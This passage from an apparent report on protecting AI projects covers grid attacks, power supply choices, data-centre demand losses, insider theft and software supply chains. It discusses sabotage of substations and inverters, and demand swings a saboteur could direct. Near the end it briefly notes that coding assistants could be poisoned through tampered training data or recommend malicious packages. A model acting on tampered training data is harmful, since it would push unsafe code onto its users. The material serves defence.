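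A spare transformer costs far less than waiting for a replacement. Power Peak Digest gives recent European prices of $30,000 to $35,000 per megavolt-ampere for medium-sized units, so a 100-megavolt-ampere transformer costs at most about $3.5 million. Suppose a $30 billion site depends on ten of them, and one fails and takes two years to replace. If the owner writes the site off evenly over five years, leaving a tenth of it idle for that time wastes $1.2 billion. The spare is therefore worth buying if the chance of needing it is above about 0.3%. A site that already has surplus transformers would lose less.

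### How long grids have taken to recover from attacks

| Attack | Scale | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf, California, April 2013 | Gunfire disabled 17 transformers at one substation, but operators rerouted power and avoided a large blackout | 27 days to return the substation to service |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | Hackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three electricity distributors | 1 to 6 hours, though normal computer control took months |
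| Kyiv, December 2016 | Hackers cut about a fifth of the city's power at one substation | About an hour |
| Moore County, North Carolina, December 2022 | Gunfire at two substations cut off about 45,000 customers | About four days |
| Poland, December 2025 | Hackers attacked about 30 wind and solar sites and two heat and power plants | Electricity production continued |
| Berlin, January 2026 | Arson on power cables cut off about 45,000 households | About four days |
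| Germany, September 2026 | Suspected sabotage at two substations took 4.2 gigawatts of generation offline | No general outage |

Ukraine restored power quickly after both cyberattacks because its heavy equipment survived. In 2015 crews drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand. A utility with fewer field staff, or with equipment that nobody can operate manually, would take longer to restore power.

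Damage from gunfire and arson took days or weeks to fix, but no customers had to wait years for a new transformer, because crews could repair equipment, fit spares or reroute power. These cases do not show what would happen in the worst outcome, the loss of several large transformers with no spares. Russia's missile and drone strikes on Ukraine's grid since 2022 come closer, having destroyed many transformers and left Ukraine relying partly on units donated from abroad.

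In Poland, the wind and solar sites kept generating, but the grid operator could no longer monitor or control them. One of the targeted heat and power plants serves nearly half a million people, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national team that handles cyberattacks. The attackers failed to cut off the plant's heat supply. In August, CERT Polska (2026) revealed the attack on the second plant after an investigation of more than three months.

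CERT Polska attributed the cyberattack on Poland's energy sector to a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a different group, according to The Hacker News (2026). *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps* reports that US agencies advise operators to plan for control devices that no longer work, since replacing them could prolong an outage.

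The German incidents happened on the same day. Associated Press' *German authorities probe suspected sabotage after 2 power substation disruptions* (2026) reports that devices found near the Jänschwalde power station caused short circuits, and that police called a later short circuit near Cologne a deliberate act. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* (2026) reports that the second incident disconnected five generating units, but consumers kept their supply. A data centre that depended directly on those units would have lost power. Martin Braun of the Fraunhofer research organisation said in The Insider's *Coordinated attacks on energy infrastructure could cause major regional outages in Germany* (2026) that attackers could cause long regional outages, but that a lasting national blackout would be far harder to cause.

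In February 2024 US agencies said that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group, had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The intrusions caused no outage, but the agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis. China denies involvement. To remove such an intruder, an operator has to find every hidden point of access and rebuild the affected systems, rather than just install spare parts, and may never be certain that it has finished.

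### Chinese-made grid equipment

Inverters convert the direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that grids use. Many connect to the internet so that the maker can monitor and update them. In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts had found communication devices in some Chinese inverters, and cellular radios in some batteries, that were not listed in the product documents. The report relied on two unnamed people, who did not say which companies had made the equipment or how many units were affected.

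The US Department of Energy did not confirm the discovery. It said that manufacturers did not always disclose what their products could do, and that an undisclosed function might not be malicious. An unlisted radio could be a back door or a part left over from another model. Ordinary remote access is enough to do harm. Reuters also reported that in November 2024 someone in China had disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere, apparently because of a dispute between two suppliers.

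The public evidence for the claim about transformers is weaker. Harris and Harris write that Chinese-made transformers are "known" to have contained back-door electronics, but the only source they appear to link to is a story by CBN News, an American Christian broadcaster. In 2019 the US government diverted a Chinese transformer to a national laboratory for examination. A former White House official later said the examiners had found hardware that would let someone in China switch the transformer off, but the government has not published the results. Specialists who dispute the story point out that a transformer is mostly steel, copper and oil, with few electronics that could receive a command. The sensors and controls attached to it are a more plausible place for a back door.

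Official documents from 2026 are more cautious than Harris and Harris. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) says that foreign equipment "might have" digital back doors. The American communications regulator, the FCC (2026), quotes officials who warn that flaws in inverters "could enable" foreign companies to turn the inverters off. Neither document describes a back door that anyone has found. Officials may have secret evidence, but the public record supports treating these devices as a risk, not as proven tools of sabotage.

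### Restrictions since 2025

On 28 July 2026 the FCC stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters unless the defence or homeland security department clears them. On 20 August it narrowed the rule to inverters that connect to the public grid and can communicate remotely, and exempted those that qualify for a tax credit for American manufacturing. It excluded off-grid inverters because officials expected any harm to stay local. That reasoning is weaker for an off-grid AI site, where a local failure could stop the whole project.

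The White House's order of 26 August covers far more equipment, including transformers, circuit breakers, backup generators and some UPS systems. It bars purchases from suppliers tied to certain foreign governments if the energy secretary finds the risk too high. The secretary can also order owners to isolate or replace equipment they already have, after considering whether secure replacements are available. The law firm McGuireWoods says the implementing rules are due by 24 December. An earlier order, from 2020, had little lasting effect because President Biden paused and then rescinded it in 2021, according to *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order*. projectfinance.law's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* says the administration is also considering banning Chinese equipment inside data centres.

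The US order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment could lengthen the wait for transformers. Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment* estimates that supplies of power transformers were already 15% short of demand in 2026. Utilities had largely avoided Chinese suppliers, but data centre companies had been buying large Chinese transformers to get them sooner. It is still unclear how far the order applies to equipment that serves only a data centre.

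*Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality* (Trabish, 2026) reports that industry groups supported the order's aim but objected to restricting equipment by where it comes from instead of what it can do. A Texas law comes closer to their approach by focusing on remote access, as Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026) explains. The industry's objection is strong for a plain transformer, because a buyer can remove or replace the parts that communicate and keep the steel and copper. It is weaker for an inverter, which cannot work without its software. Neither approach solves the separate problem that China could stop selling spare parts.

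### Choosing a supply for a 1-gigawatt site

A second grid connection protects a site against the failure of one line or substation. The two connections should lead to different substations and reach the site by different routes. If each is out of service 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year, and the failures are independent, both will be out together for about half a minute a year. But a regional blackout can cut off both. In April 2025 a fault that was not an attack blacked out most of mainland Spain and Portugal for hours. At the transformer prices above, a full second set for a 1-gigawatt site would cost $30 million to $35 million. New lines, land and switchgear could add far more, depending on the distance.

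Batteries respond faster than any generator, but their cost rises with every hour of backup. At an assumed $200 per kilowatt-hour, a battery plant that could run the site for four hours would cost $800 million, and one that could run it for a week would cost about $34 billion, as much as the data centre itself. Batteries can also catch fire, and China makes most of the world's cells.

On-site gas turbines can run for months and protect the site from grid failures. Noble reports that average prices rose from about $2,000 to $3,000 per kilowatt in six months. Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* cites a forecast of only $600 per kilowatt by 2027, probably for the turbine without the rest of the plant. A site with no grid connection needs spare turbines to cover repairs and breakdowns. To supply 1 gigawatt, it could buy twelve 100-megawatt units,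 two of them spare, for $3.6 billion at Noble's higher price. Using 500-megawatt units would require three, one of them spare, and raise the total to $4.5 billion. Smaller turbines also arrive sooner.

Harris and Harris say new gas plants of several hundred megawatts take five to seven years to build, but could take just over two without delays over permits and parts. They think 3 to 5 gigawatts at one site is possible if the government sets aside concerns about carbon emissions. Energy Department staff told them in late 2024 that no single place could get more than 1 gigawatt within a couple of years. Harris and Harris suspect the staff considered only low-carbon sources. The queue for turbines has grown since then, so the optimistic estimate is harder to meet for anyone who has not already ordered them.

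Gas also makes the site depend on a pipeline. Few sites can store much gas, so a break in the pipeline or a cyberattack on its operator could stop every turbine at once. The grid and the gas supply can also fail together, as they did in Texas in February 2021, when cold weather froze gas equipment and power cuts stopped some of the machinery that produced and moved the gas. A second pipeline helps, as do turbines that can switch to stored fuel oil. Sites that use imported gas also risk shortages and price rises. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* reports that the world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply in 2026, which sharply raised prices in Europe and Asia.

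A site could also run off the grid, mostly on solar power. In *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI*, Reinhardt (2025) proposes about 90% solar power and 10% gas, with batteries for the hours without sun. The design needs 51 square kilometres of solar panels for 500 megawatts, so a 1-gigawatt site would need about 102. It would use much less gas than a site powered only by turbines and need no new transmission line. But Reinhardt, whose company works on such systems, knew of no data centre that ran this way and acknowledged that the control software for a site this size did not yet exist. An attack on that software could shut down the whole site, which would have no grid power as a backup.

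| Supply | Risk it removes | Risk it adds | Published or estimated cost for 1 gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second grid connection | Loss of one line or substation | More equipment to guard, and possible false confidence about regional blackouts | $30 million to $35 million for transformers, plus lines and land |
| Four hours of batteries | Short outages | Fire, and dependence on Chinese cells | About $800 million |
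| On-site gas | Long grid outages | Failure of one pipeline, and fuel prices | $3.6 billion to $4.5 billion, plus fuel |
| Off-grid solar, gas and batteries | Grid failures and most fuel shortages | Unproven control software, and no outside supply | $50 billion to $60 billion, apparently including the data centre |

The last figure is double Reinhardt's estimate of $25 billion to $30 billion for building and equipping a 500-megawatt site, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

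A project should normally begin with spare transformers and a second grid connection, because they cost little compared with the accelerators they keep running. It should then add enough batteries to save checkpoints and start the generators. Generating all of its power on site makes most sense where the grid connection would arrive years late or a long outage would be disastrous. Even then, it is safer to keep the grid connection as a backup, provided that a grid fault cannot also shut down the site's own generators.

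## Preventing data centres from destabilising the grid

Backup power protects a data centre from grid faults, but if many sites switch to it at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilise the grid. Three times since 2024, brief faults on power lines in Virginia have led data centres to drop more than a gigawatt of demand. Large training runs can cause a separate problem, because the power they draw rises and falls with each round of calculation.

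### How a voltage dip becomes a loss of demand

A short circuit on a transmission line pulls down the voltage across the surrounding area. Breakers disconnect the line, usually within a tenth of a second, and the voltage recovers. They then reconnect the line automatically in case the fault has gone. If it hasn't, the voltage dips again.

Servers and cooling equipment tolerate voltage dips badly, so a data centre's uninterruptible power supply (UPS) takes over as soon as one occurs. How the site returns to grid power depends on its equipment, according to *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. A UPS that runs on batteries normally returns the site to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. A rotary UPS, which uses a flywheel and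 a diesel engine, usually stays on its own power until staff switch it back by hand. Some sites also count dips and stay on backup power after a set number, typically three within a minute.

*3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine article by an Amazon engineer who designs data centre power systems, points out that the servers keep running without an error when a data centre disconnects from the grid. But companies copy the same designs from site to site, which causes many sites to disconnect together.

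Power stations cannot cut their output as quickly as data centres can switch to backup power. The surplus energy makes the stations' generators spin faster, which raises the grid's frequency above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage rises too, because the lines suddenly carry less power while equipment that supports the voltage under heavy demand is still connected. If the voltage rises far enough, more data centres may switch to backup.

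The remedy is ride-through, the ability of a generator or large consumer to stay connected during a brief disturbance. Wind and solar farms once had a similar problem because their inverters disconnected too readily. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for them in 2019.

### The loss of July 2024

On the evening of 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester (a device that protects equipment from voltage surges) failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The breakers at the two ends of the line tried to reconnect it at different times, which produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but each cut nearby voltage to 25–40% of normal.

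The grid lost about 1,500 megawatts of demand, and NERC found that data centres' own equipment had disconnected all of it. About 1,260 megawatts dropped off at the third voltage dip and did not return for hours. The schemes that count dips had reacted to the power line's normal attempts to reconnect, because nobody had coordinated the systems, although each worked as designed.

Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7% above normal, and operators had to disconnect some voltage-support equipment. A similar event followed in February 2025. PJM put that loss at about 1,500 megawatts and NERC at 1,800, according to Utility Dive.

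### The loss of July 2026

The largest event so far began at 07:56 on 22 July 2026, when a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. The sleeve had apparently overheated because the bolts on a connection were not properly tightened. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) presents these preliminary findings from Dominion, the local utility, alongside PJM's data. Dominion planned to complete a formal investigation in September.

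The breakers cleared each short circuit within about 50 milliseconds, as they should, but data centres switched to backup power during the attempts to reconnect the line. The first wave removed 2,970 megawatts of demand from the grid, which raised the voltage and caused a second wave of 1,099 megawatts to switch, according to PJM.

Published figures for the total differ mainly because they measure different things.

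| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| "More than 3 gigawatts" | Early estimate from PJM's operating data, reported the same day |
| 2,970 megawatts | Dominion's figure for the first wave |
| 3,779 megawatts, rounded to 3,800 | Fall in demand across PJM's whole region |
| 3,869 megawatts, rounded to 3,900 | Fall in demand in Dominion's area |
| 4,069 megawatts | The two waves added together |

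The early estimate comes from *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026). *Large Load Risk*, by Texas RE, which oversees grid reliability in Texas, also gives roughly 3 gigawatts, which is close to the size of the first wave alone. The two waves may add up to more than the net fall in demand because some sites had returned to the grid before others left. PJM's regional figure also includes any ordinary change in demand elsewhere during that minute. About 3.8 gigawatts is therefore the best figure for the whole event.

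PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, where the rules allow 30, and customers returned to grid power within half an hour. The grid suffered no lasting harm, though McLaughlin reports that households noticed flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators and air conditioners. Dominion also found that one data centre had fed current back into the faulty line. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said that data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after such a routine fault.

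### How far the frequency moved

Engineers measure a grid's frequency response as the sudden imbalance, in megawatts, that shifts its frequency by 0.1 hertz. If the response is R, the loss of P megawatts of demand raises the frequency by roughly

0.1 × P ÷ R hertz

Virginia belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, the linked grid that covers most of eastern North America. The table shows the interconnection's frequency response during each event, calculated from an assumed starting frequency of exactly 60 hertz.

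| Loss | Megawatts | Rise in frequency | Implied response per 0.1 hertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 1,500 | 0.047 hertz | 3,190 megawatts |
| July 2026, first wave only | 2,970 | 0.092 hertz | 3,230 megawatts |
| July 2026, whole loss | 3,800 | 0.092 hertz | 4,130 megawatts |

Based on the frequency response measured in 2024, losing 3,800 megawatts of demand should have raised the frequency by 0.119 hertz, and the first wave alone should have raised it by 0.093 hertz. The actual rise was 0.092 hertz. This suggests that the frequency peaked before the second wave, and that generators were already reducing their output when that wave came. However, the timing is uncertain. Dominion puts the second wave at 07:57:40, but PJM's readings show nearly the whole loss by 07:56:45. The response also depends on which generators are running, so the close match may be partly luck.

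NERC requires each interconnection to have enough frequency response to survive a very large generator failure without automatically cutting off customers. When it adopted its current method, it set the size of that failure at about 3,200 megawatts for the Eastern Interconnection, based on the two largest single failures combined. The 2024 event was less than half that size, and the 2026 event exceeded it by almost a fifth.

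A loss of demand raises the grid's frequency, so it does not trigger the cuts to customers that a loss of generation can. But NERC notes that planners have traditionally prepared for large losses of generation, not of demand. Voltage near the data centres may also rise too high well before frequency does, because voltage depends on local conditions while frequency is shared across the whole interconnection.

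### Power swings during training

A training run can disturb the grid even when no equipment has failed. The accelerators draw nearly full power while they calculate and much less while they exchange results. Because they work in step, the whole site's demand rises and falls with them. If a 1-gigawatt site used 40% less power during each exchange, its demand would swing by 400 megawatts each time.

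After a disturbance on a grid, one group of generators can speed up while a distant group slows down, and they swing back and forth, often over a few seconds, until the motion dies away. If a training run's demand changes at a similar rhythm, it can keep the motion going, just as small, well-timed pushes keep a child's swing moving.

In the simplest model, a matching rhythm makes the movement larger than a slow change of the same size would by a factor of

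1 ÷ (2 × ζ)

where ζ (zeta) is the damping ratio, which measures how quickly the motion dies away. With a damping ratio of 5%, the movement is ten times as large. A real grid has many such rhythms, and a site may have little effect on most of them. NERC has nevertheless observed significant oscillations from large computing sites as well as sudden losses of demand.

Ride-through settings do not prevent these swings, because the site stays connected throughout. An operator can instead stagger the work, limit how fast demand changes or give the accelerators extra calculations during each exchange. The extra calculations waste electricity. Batteries or capacitors can also supply the peaks and recharge during the dips. In the example above, if each round lasted ten seconds, half of it at each level, the storage would need to hold only about 280 kilowatt-hours, but it would have to deliver 200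 megawatts thousands of times a day, which would wear out many ordinary batteries.

An AI project may want this equipment for secrecy as well, since the SL5 draft already calls for a smoothed power supply.

### From advice to binding rules

American rules on large computing sites have developed quickly since 2025, but most of the strictest are not yet in force. In September 2025 NERC sent grid companies a set of recommendations and asked what they were doing. Their answers showed that they generally had no specific procedures for the problems of large computing sites (Lauby, 2026, *NERC Large Load Actions*).

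On 4 May 2026 NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind, with seven "essential actions". NERC's *Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) includes the draft alert, which tells grid companies to collect detailed models of each computing site, study the stability of their area every year, test new sites before they start and install fault recorders. It also tells them to make sure that ordinary faults do not cause sites to disconnect from the grid. The companies had to report back by 3 August, but NERC cannot penalise them for failing to carry out the actions. The alert does not bind data centres directly.

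On 18 June, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told PJM that its rules lacked ride-through requirements and limits on how fast large consumers could change their demand, as PJM reported in September. On 16 July, six days before the record loss, FERC ordered NERC to submit binding standards by the end of the year (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*).

NERC's proposed rules passed a ballot in October. They would apply to computing sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or above, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). An earlier draft set the threshold at 20 megawatts. NERC and PJM both sent proposals to FERC in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

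NERC's first standards cover connection terms and data. They do not set the minimum disturbance a site must ride through, which Wharton expects NERC to add in 2027. PJM (2026) already serves about 10 gigawatts of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30 gigawatts more by 2030. On 16 November, rather than wait for NERC, it proposed its own ride-through rules, which it says would have reduced the effects of the July event.

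| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What a large site has to do |
|---|---|---|
| NERC's Level 3 alert | In effect as advice to grid companies | Supply models and settings if the grid company makes this a condition of service |
| Texas ride-through rules | In force since 1 August | Stay connected during the disturbances the rules specify |
| NERC's first standards | Passed a ballot in October; need FERC's approval | Register with NERC, meet the grid company's connection terms and supply data on how the site disconnects and recovers |
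| PJM's ride-through rules | Awaiting FERC's approval; proposed start on 16 January 2027 | Comply before connecting, or within a year for an existing site |
| NERC's second set of standards | Expected in 2027 | Meet national minimum requirements for ride-through |

A large site in Texas already has a duty to stay connected through brief grid disturbances, while one in Virginia mostly has to prepare for such a duty. The Virginia operator can start by checking how its uninterruptible power supply responds when the local line tries to reconnect after a fault. It can then remove or reset any scheme that disconnects the site after a set number of voltage dips, install recorders, and agree with the grid company how quickly the site will return after a disturbance. A slow, planned return matters because several gigawatts of demand coming back at once would cause another imbalance.

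Operators also have a practical reason to share their settings. POWER Magazine reports that, under guidance for Texas planners, a site whose settings are in doubt is assumed to disconnect and stay disconnected when voltage falls below 75% of normal for 20 milliseconds. If an operator can prove that its equipment performs better than this, planners can model the site more accurately, which may make it easier to connect.

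The main objection to ride-through is that it may expose expensive machines to bad power. A battery UPS can reduce this risk by carrying the servers through a dip and then returning the site to the grid almost at once. Cooling motors and older equipment are harder to adapt. According to POWER Magazine, some changes will take years and part of the existing equipment cannot ride through at all. PJM's one-year deadline could therefore be difficult for older sites to meet.

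### Accidents and deliberate disruption

A lightning arrester failed in the 2024 loss, and a badly tightened connection apparently caused the 2026 loss. There is no evidence that anyone triggered either event on purpose.

Officials have begun to consider that saboteurs could use data centres to destabilise the grid. In October 2026 PJM said that "coordinated, malicious acts" remained a threat to reliability and were a further reason for better controls, incident reporting and recovery plans. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares data centres with aluminium smelters, which have to change their demand slowly. Software controls a data centre's accelerators, so its demand can change by gigawatts in a fraction of a second. IFP argues that these swings would be an even larger problem if a saboteur directed them.

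Since at least the 2010s, researchers have studied how manipulating demand could disrupt a grid, mostly in simulations. No publicly confirmed attack has used data centres in this way. The accidents show that nearly 4 gigawatts of demand can disappear suddenly, but not that an outsider could cause this at will or that it would produce a blackout. The grid absorbed the largest loss within minutes.

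Ride-through rules would reduce part of the risk. Sites that stayed connected during a fault, such as a damaged power line, would not add a second shock to the grid, whether the fault was accidental or deliberate. The rules would do much less against an intruder who controlled a site's computers or power equipment, because the intruder could cut demand even when there was no disturbance on the grid.

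Protecting against such an intruder depends on the same measures that protect the site, such as a separate network for building controls and tight limits on remote access. Devices that limit how fast demand can change would also help, provided an intruder could not switch them off from the same network. PJM plans to develop limits on this rate later. A company that runs many sites should not let one account or software update change the power settings at all of them.

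The new rules create a security problem because grid companies will hold detailed records of how large sites respond to disturbances, which a spy or saboteur would find useful. NERC has procedures for protecting confidential information in its reports, but each grid company also has to protect the original files.

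## Protecting research staff, offices and software tools

An AI project can secure its chips, sites and power and still lose its algorithmic secrets, because its researchers still know those secrets when they leave work. Researchers also discuss the secrets in meeting rooms, type them into messaging services and write code with other companies' tools.

### Why algorithmic secrets are harder to guard than weights

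Thiergart points out that a slow outbound link can delay the theft of weights but not of a training method, which may be only a few lines of code. Encryption doesn't help much either, because researchers have to read the method to use it.

A few administrators can control access to a model's weights, but hundreds of people may need to know how the next model is trained. If each person who knows a secret has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63% if 1,000 people know it and 3% if 30 do.

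When someone reveals a company's research method in conversation, there is no transfer log to investigate. If a rival starts using the same method a few months later, the company can't easily tell whether the rival stole it or discovered it independently. The company also can't take back what a researcher knows when that person changes jobs. The law protects specific trade secrets but lets people use their general skills, and the two are often hard to tell apart.

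Harris and Harris say they received updates on private training runs as early as 2020, when they were independent researchers, and that leaks remain extremely common. A former senior intelligence official told them that unpublished Google research had reached China and become widely available to university students there. They give no public evidence for this claim. Thiergart adds that stolen methods can help a saboteur as well as a competitor, because someone who knows how a company trains its models can plan a better-informed attack.

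### Could one insight make training ten times cheaper?

According to Harris and Harris, current and former laboratory researchers generally believe that a single insight could sometimes make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. The researchers are anonymous. Harris and Harris illustrate the claim with a hypothetical fall in training cost from $10 billion to $1 billion.

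Their public example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. They say that three conceptually simple techniques made it more than ten times as efficient. If three techniques contribute equally to a tenfold gain, each one contributes a factor of

10^(1/3) ≈ 2.2

The example is therefore evidence about the three techniques combined, rather than any one insight. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million accelerator-hours, about one-eleventh of the 30.8 million Meta used for its largest Llama 3.1 model. But the two models also differed in size, data and engineering, so the three techniques may not explain the whole gap.

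The rate of past progress provides another check. If better methods halve the computation needed every eight months, a tenfold gain takes about 27 months, so a single tenfold insight would be worth more than two years of the whole field's progress. Such insights are rare but possible. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the transformer, the 2017 design behind most current language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of between 3 and 46. Google published that design, so others could use it without stealing it.

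The claim about the ten-minute conversation is more believable, at least for the central idea. The listener might still need weeks of experiments to make it work at full scale, but would avoid spending months on ideas that fail.

A method can be worth guarding even if its gain is small. Cutting the cost of training by a factor of k saves 1 − 1/k of that cost. On a $1 billion training run, a tenfold gain saves $900 million, a twofold gain $500 million and a 1.2-fold gain $167 million.

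### Linwei Ding and Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, the Google engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to trial evidence summarised in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's accelerators, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded his own company in China. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. He downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023.

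In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Only economic espionage requires a link to a foreign state, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* explains. On 20 August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

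The judge found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that he meant to give it secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 he hoped to "make money off the Chinese government". By then he had finished copying the files to his cloud account. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that timing and even a defendant's ineptitude can make it harder to prove that a theft was meant to help a foreign government.

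Ding's lawyer had told the jury that Ding never used, transferred or tried to sell the files (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

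In October the US government imposed sanctions on Ding's company, on the Chinese start-up investor MiraclePlus and on three related entities. Officials accused them of taking part in or supporting the theft, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions are an administrative decision, not a court finding of guilt. Harris and Harris had listed Ding's case among Chinese efforts to spy on American companies, but after the August ruling it stands as a proven theft by an employee, and a link to a state has not been proven.

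### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder hidden behind a television in a conference room used by executives. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him. According to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the criminal complaint alleges that cameras recorded the engineer near the room about six times in September, although he had no authority to enter it. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him checking behind the television. The complaint also alleges that he left a bag containing a second recorder elsewhere in the building.

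He faces one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government, and the complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings. OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

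The two sides disagree about the defendant's links to Saudi Arabia, where he is a citizen. Prosecutors said that a Saudi military official booked a flight out of the United States for the defendant's wife and son after the arrest (Ortutay and Marcelo, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*). Defence lawyers replied that the official was the wife's brother-in-law, and that the defendant had bought the family's original tickets more than two weeks before the alleged bugging so that they could spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia.

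A judge refused bail in October but granted it on 24 November, on a $1 million bond. The judge said there was not enough evidence that the engineer was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was over. The trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

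The recorder could have captured plans and methods without access to the company's network, whoever planted it. A company can reduce this risk with regular searches, cameras at the doors of sensitive rooms and a ban on personal devices inside them. Harris and Harris warn that specialised microphones can also pick up conversations from outside, and that eavesdroppers are harder to spot in a busy city. The former special forces and intelligence staff they interviewed recommended new offices far from cities. Harris and Harris expect many of the best researchers to accept such a move because they regard their work as a calling, though Thiergart doubts this. *Security Architecture Overview* would allow secure offices in places such as San Francisco if they meet the same building rules as remote sites. A company could start with a few shielded meeting rooms for discussing its most valuable secrets.

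### Disputes between companies

Most other AI cases from 2025 and 2026 are commercial. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving to join OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI, which denied stealing any secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the first version of that suit because it did not adequately describe misconduct by OpenAI itself, but let xAI file again. In a criminal case, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal chip-design data and was sentenced to time served, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

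Court cases are a poor guide to how much states spy. They include only people who were caught, and a skilled intelligence service is harder to catch than an engineer looking for a new job. Governments may also choose not to disclose the cases they discover. The public record does show that ordinary commercial motives are enough to cause serious leaks.

### Software from outside suppliers

A thief may not need to recruit an insider if an outside supplier's software gives access to the company's systems. An intruder who reaches only the business systems can still find data that would help a spy. Salary records may show which employees are most valuable or which might welcome an offer of money. Staff messages may also describe unpublished methods, and the safeguards on the model weights would not protect those messages.

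A large company may use hundreds of outside services for payroll, sales, messaging and customer support. It cannot repair a supplier's servers, but it can limit what each supplier holds by deleting old records, giving each service access only to the data it needs and replacing access keys often. Research teams can discuss unpublished methods on a separate system that no outside service can read. Contracts should require suppliers to report a breach quickly, because otherwise the customer may not know which keys to cancel.

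### Open-source libraries and coding tools

AI researchers also rely on thousands of free software packages, many of them maintained by volunteers. Harris and Harris note that attackers have compromised libraries used by the leading laboratories. In December 2022, for example, people who installed a test version of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, could receive a malicious package that copied files from their machines. In 2024 an engineer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many versions of Linux. The person who added it had spent more than two years earning the trust of the tool's maintainer.

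A company can keep its own store of approved software packages and block direct downloads from the internet. If it waits a week before accepting a new release, others may find any malicious code in it first. But the wait also delays fixes for known flaws, which attackers can now exploit within about ten hours. Urgent security fixes therefore need a faster route, with staff ready to review them at any time.

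A coding assistant run by another company may send unpublished code to that company's servers, and any coding assistant may recommend a malicious package. Harris and Harris warn that attackers could also tamper with the data used to train these tools. An AI laboratory can keep its code in-house by using its own model as the assistant, but the model's suggestions may still be unsafe.

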